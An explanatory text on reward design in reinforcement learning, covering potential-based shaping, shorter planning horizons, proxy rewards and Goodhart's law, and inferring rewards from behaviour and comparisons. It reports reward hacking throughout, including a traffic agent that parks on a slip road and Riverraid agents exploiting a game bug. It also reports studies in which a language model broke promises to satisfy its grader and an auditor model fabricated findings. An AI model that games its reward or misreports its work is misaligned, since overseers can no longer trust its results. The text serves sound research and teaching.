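Reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, can go wrong. In an example from Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a cyclist loses 1 for every step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

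The remedy is to take the bonus back when the cyclist retreats. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, with discounting, these additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because all the potentials in between cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the policy does, and the ordering of the policies survives. For the cyclist, with no discounting and a potential that rises by 3 per step, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 4. Going back and forth loses 2 each time, exactly as it did without the shaping.

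Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the MDP, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to do so, except multiplying them by a positive constant. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

In the workshop with γ = 0.9, these are the immediate rewards that a one-step planner compares when the machine is worn:

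| Φ for a good machine | Φ for a worn machine | Run | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| 77.1 | 64.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |

The second row uses the optimal values as potentials. Running the worn machine then scores 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 − 64.4, or about −2.4, and repairing it scores −5 + 0.9 × 77.1 − 64.4, which is 0, so the planner repairs it. With these potentials, the best action in every state scores 0 on average and any worse action scores less, so the planner doesn't need to look further ahead.

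A designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the problem, but a rough guess can be enough. The one-step planner repairs whenever the potential of a good machine exceeds that of a worn one by more than 10, so the designer doesn't need to know that the true difference is 12.7. For a robot whose moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the approximate number of steps left, estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

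For a planner that looks H steps ahead, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every plan, so shaping has the same effect as adding an estimate of the value of each plan's final state. The earlier bound for greedy policies therefore applies to the one-step planner, with Φ as its estimate of the optimal values. Wiewiora (2011) proved a similar equivalence for learning algorithms, which make the same updates with shaping as they would without it if the potential were added to their initial value estimates.

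A bad potential can still make a limited planner choose the wrong action, even though it doesn't change the ordering of the policies. At γ = 0.5 it is best never to repair the machine, and the one-step planner gets this right without shaping. If a good machine's potential is 20 and a worn one's is 0, repairing scores 5 and running scores 4, so the planner chooses to repair.

The bird's bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently isn't a difference of potentials, and it never fades. This was useful because a bird that can't see the worms has to keep searching, but it carries the risk that Ng and colleagues identified. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent may pursue exploration bonuses at the expense of the real reward, and they work on forms of shaping that prevent this. Potential-based rewards can also have only modest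 benefits. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that they hardly sped up learning on a simulated humanoid robot, though the results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards.

### Planning with a shorter horizon

Lowering the discount factor can change which policy is best, but it sometimes improves the result. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied planners that estimate transition probabilities from limited data. They judged policies with the true discount factor γ but planned with a smaller one, g.

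The workshop shows why this might help. Suppose the owner knows the rewards but has to estimate how often a good machine wears out. If g is below 0.6, a repair isn't worthwhile even if the machine never wears out again, so the planner never repairs, whatever the estimate. This protects it from bad data but also makes it skip repairs it should make. With a higher g, the decision depends on the estimate, and a few lucky runs could make repairs look better than they are.

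Jiang and colleagues prove a general version by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some transition probabilities. At g = 0 there is only one, if no state has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as g rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. A planner with more policies to choose from can fit the noise in its data more closely.

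With rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples for each action in each state, their bound on the loss is

(γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + (2 / (1 − g)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and N is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to 0 as g approaches γ. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with g and shrinks with more data. The bound is too loose for choosing g in practice. At γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, the first term alone is 98, when no policy can lose more than 100.

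The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. The best g averaged below about 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. A planner can choose g without knowing the true model by planning with part of the data and checking which g does best on the rest. This came close to the best fixed g for every amount of data.

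The same pattern appeared in UCT on the rock-collecting problem, where the simulator was accurate but the search tree contained only a sample of possible outcomes. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, UCT always earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

A single horizon may not suit every state, since a model can be more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and sets the horizon there accordingly. If the model is exact and the planner can solve it fully, a shorter horizon can't improve the policy. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that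 keep the loss from a shorter horizon small in that case.

### Automated reward design

Recent methods automate the search for a guiding reward. *RF-Agent* (2026) has a language model write reward functions as code and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which ones to develop further. Each node holds a reward function and the feedback from training an agent with it, so the language model can use the whole history of attempts. This is close to the optimal reward problem, with programs as the candidates. Like that problem, it takes a lot of computation because each new candidate needs its own training run.

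The best reward for guiding a learner can also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies rewards that adapt to the learner's current policy. In one of its proofs, the designer first penalises only the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner has dropped that action, the designer penalises the two worst, and so on. The first reward would describe the goal poorly, because it treats the second-worst action as equal to the best.

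Robots often need a reward for partial progress, which is hard to compute from camera images. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score images against a written goal, such as opening a door. It learned from pairs of situations in 24 simulated tasks, using only which of the two had the higher reward. On new data, it ranked over 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because a robot that has just dropped an object can look almost the same as one still holding it.

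Ranking the rewards correctly doesn't guarantee that the policies are ranked correctly, although Krack and colleagues justify this method by arguing that the order of the rewards matters more than their scale. If the workshop's rewards were 10, 4 and −50 instead of 10, 4 and −5, their order would be the same, but at γ = 0.9 the best policy would be never to repair the machine.

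## Wrong rewards and rewards inferred from people

Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they give the planner a proxy reward. For example, they may reward average speed when they want short journeys, because speed is easier to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, which are a fair guide to what students know until the students have enough reason to cheat.

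### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but 0 for the kitchen. It never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, so it is safe if the robot's policy is deterministic. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

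Even the safer proxy can be hacked if policies may be randomised. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads is worth 0.5 on average, both to the owner and under the proxy, so the proxy ranks it higher although it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value).

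The proof is simplest if a policy can toss a biased coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that neither reward is trivial and that they never disagree. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. For any third policy, under each reward, some mixture of the best and worst policies is equally good. Suppose this mixture chooses the best policy with probability 30% under the true reward and 50% under the proxy. A mixture that chooses it with probability 40% is then better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. This contradicts the assumption, so the two probabilities are equal for every policy. Both rewards therefore rank policies by the same probability, which makes them equivalent.

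A policy that depends only on the current state can't use the result of an earlier coin toss, but the theorem still holds because returns are linear in the visit counts. It also holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

When there are finitely many policies, a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The paper also shows that planners with the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities also rank some policies in the wrong order in nearly all cases. Limiting the planner to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that this can be avoided.

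A proxy is hackable if it orders a single pair of policies wrongly, even if no planner would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. Experiments are needed to find out how often proxies fail in practice.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

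| Task | Proxies | True performance fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, a car controlled by the network has to join a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down.

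Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes automatically by comparing each network's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even after training, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

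Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy objective, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why true performance can rise and then fall. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and the return grows steadily as a policy moves in that direction. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when the angle between them is zero, ignoring any part of either reward that can't affect the ranking.

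A small example shows what can go wrong. A baker works up to six hours a day. A sourdough loaf takes two hours and a tray of rolls takes one. The owner wants only sourdough, but the proxy gives 1 for each loaf and 1 for each tray. Starting from an empty schedule, a planner that always moves in the direction of the steepest rise in the proxy takes this path:

| Loaves | Trays | Hours | Proxy return | True return |
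|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The proxy is at 45° to the true reward, so both returns rise at first. Two loaves and two trays fill the day, and the planner can then raise the proxy return only by replacing each loaf with two trays. That change is in a direction about 117° from the true reward, so the true return falls.

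If the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

A step that gains little proxy reward for its length is nearly at right angles to the proxy vector, so it might reduce a true reward that tilts slightly away from the step. In the bakery, replacing a loaf with two trays gains 1 over a distance of √5, or about 0.45 per unit of distance. The proxy vector (1, 1) has a length of 1.41, so at θ = 45° the threshold is 1 and the planner should stop at two loaves. If θ were at most 10°, the threshold would be about 0.25 and the planner could safely continue.

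Stopping early gives up some reward, since the baker could have made three loaves. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule with about 30,000 combinations of random rewards, small environments and other settings. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. The rule prevented every such fall but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Rewards written by people aren't random, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The rule also depends on a reliable value of θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer believes, the true return can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

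### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Speed is a good guide to traffic flow as long as people drive normally and don't park on a slip road for hours. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

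This definition leads to a guarantee for any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its reward over that policy's visits. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. If the new policy visits only half of the base policy's usual situations, each twice as often, χ² is 1. If it visits only a fifth of them, each five times as often, χ² is 4.

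Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

The usual penalty in training language models compares the probabilities of actions instead of visits. Small changes in those probabilities can add up over a long task. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. These are the true returns with each kind of penalty:

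| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits did better than the penalty on actions in all four tasks. However, the table reports each method at the penalty size that gave the best true return, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the size that way. The Covid results also show how much a penalty can limit a planner when the base policy is poor.

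### Whether a weaker planner is safer

A planner that falls short of the optimum might do less harm if the damage comes from maximising a proxy too hard. Suppose each repair in the workshop releases fumes that do 20 units of harm, which the owner's reward omits. With γ = 0.9, a perfect planner repairs the machine every time, which gives a good machine a true value of 46.6. A planner that looks only one step ahead never repairs it and gets 61.4, the best possible value. Karwowski and colleagues also found that Goodhart's law had milder effects on short-sighted agents.

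But the one-step planner did well by luck. Poor foresight protects the designer only when finding the harmful behaviour requires planning ahead. If the owner's reward had instead left out the danger of running a worn machine, this planner would have run it forever, while a perfect planner would have repaired it.

Greater ability can also improve the true return. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without moving.

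A designer who relies on a weak planner also risks a sudden drop in true performance when the planner is upgraded. It seems better to limit how far the planner can move from behaviour that people have checked. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, does this by choosing at random from, say, the top tenth of a base policy's actions, as ranked by the proxy. No action is more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great.

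Training may teach a language model to aim at whatever its grader, the process that scores its answers, seems to reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model may behave well just because it expects a grader to catch cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to complete its task 87% of the time when the documents favoured completion, and 9% when they favoured honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The result may not hold for every model, since vigji (2026), in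 *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make some of a model's traits more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

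A designer can try to infer a reward from what people do instead of writing one. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the transition probabilities and someone's behaviour, and searches for rewards that would make that behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose we know that a workshop earns 10 from a good machine and 4 from a worn one, but we don't know what a repair costs. We see the owner, whose discount factor is 0.9, repair the machine every time it wears out. A repair that costs c also loses 4 in output and gains 0.9 × 21.4, or about 19.3, in future value, so the owner's behaviour is optimal for any c below about 15.3.

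If we don't know the other rewards either, many more sets of rewards fit the behaviour. Rewards of 0 for everything make every policy optimal, so they fit any behaviour. A reward of 1 for each repair and 0 for everything else also fits. Doubling all the rewards, or adding shaping rewards based on a potential, never changes which policy is best, so we can't detect either change from optimal behaviour.

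This matters when the inferred reward is used in a new setting. Suppose the owner buys a machine that wears out after half its runs instead of a fifth. A repair is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about 5.8. Costs of 5 and 10 both explain what the owner did with the old machine, but they lead to opposite policies for the new one. Watching the owner use both machines would narrow the range of possible costs.

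Even in the original workshop, the data show only which policy comes first, not how the owner would rank the others.

### People who plan imperfectly

Suppose the owner never repairs the machine. Perhaps a repair costs more than 15.3, or perhaps it costs 5 and the owner looks only one step ahead. The owner could even have the opposite of the usual rewards and always choose the worst policy under them. Each explanation combines a reward with a planner, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which combination is right. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

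Researchers therefore have to assume something about how people plan. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely but allows mistakes:

probability of action a in state s ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/α)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α sets how often people make mistakes. If the owner repairs a worn machine 80% of the time, the expected return from repairing it must exceed that from running it by α × ln 4, or about 1.39α. The implied cost of a repair is about 9.4 if α = 1 and about 3.6 if α = 2.

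If the assumption is right, occasional mistakes help to identify the cost. A perfect planner's choices gave only an upper limit on it, but the frequency of mistakes depends on how much reward they lose, so it can be used to estimate a single value. If α is wrong, that estimate is wrong too, and more data won't correct it.

### The stated reward as evidence

A designer's written reward is also evidence about what the designer wants, even if it isn't quite right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this approach as treating rewards as observations of the designer's intent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

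P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(true reward) × P(stated reward | true reward)

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on a map with paths and grass. The stated reward is −1 per step, and with it the robot takes short cuts across the grass. We start out thinking that there is a 10% chance that crossing grass does 1,000 units of damage. If it did, the designer would probably have noticed and changed the reward, so let the chance of this stated reward be 1% in that case and 50% if grass is harmless. The probability that grass is harmful then falls to

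(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002

The expected damage is about 2, so a short cut that saves ten steps is worth taking.

The robot then moves to a site with a pond. There was no water on the designer's map, so the designer would have written the same reward whether or not ponds damage robots. If we again start with a 10% chance of 1,000 units of damage, the stated reward doesn't change that probability, so the expected damage is 100 and the robot should go around. A planner that took the stated reward literally would drive into the pond.

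Pan and colleagues report that Hadfield-Menell's group tested their method on a ten-by-ten grid with a sensor that gave incorrect readings after training. Larger problems are harder because computing the probability of a stated reward requires knowing how the robot would behave under that reward and under the alternatives the designer might have written. This requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward.

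The method also has to assume which planner the designer had in mind. The workshop's owner might give a one-step planner a reward of 5 for repairs just to make it carry them out. If we assumed the owner chose that reward for a perfect planner, we might conclude that the owner values repairs for their own sake.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to give either one a score. Language models are commonly trained on such comparisons. The standard model assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

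P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For example, if two-thirds of people prefer A to B, r(A) − r(B) should be ln 2, or about 0.69. A program then chooses the rewards that best fit all the comparisons.

Sometimes no rewards can fit them. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The rewards would have to satisfy

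r(A) − r(B) = r(B) − r(C) = r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

But the three differences must add up to 0, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, while three times 0.69 is about 2.08. Each person's preferences are transitive, and the cycle appears only when we pool them. The best-fitting scalar reward gives all three answers the same value, which predicts an even split for every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the features that a reward model uses to describe answers. They split the model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to tell different answers apart, and shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from disagreements that no scalar reward can fit, and tends to grow because more detailed features expose more cycles. In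 experiments on one synthetic and three real sets of preferences, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

In the example with three answers, the error can move from one part to the other. If A and C have the same features, the model has to give them the same reward, and all the error comes from the coarse features. If all three answers have different features, all the error comes from the cycle. The lowest possible total error is the same in both cases. More generally, extra features can't make the best fit worse when the data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough, because the model can ignore them. The advantage of a moderate number of features probably comes from limits on the data or the training.

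A learned reward is still a proxy, and it is most reliable for answers like those that people compared. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a language model, using a small learned reward as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Maximising the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while maximising it with their χ² penalty raised the true reward to 16.9.

Another option is to use comparisons directly during training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to fabricate alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations was more robust, though they also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false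 alarms low.

But comparing every answer with a fixed reference doesn't remove cycles. If we score the three answers by their chance of beating A, C comes first. A comes first if we use B as the reference, and B comes first if we use C.
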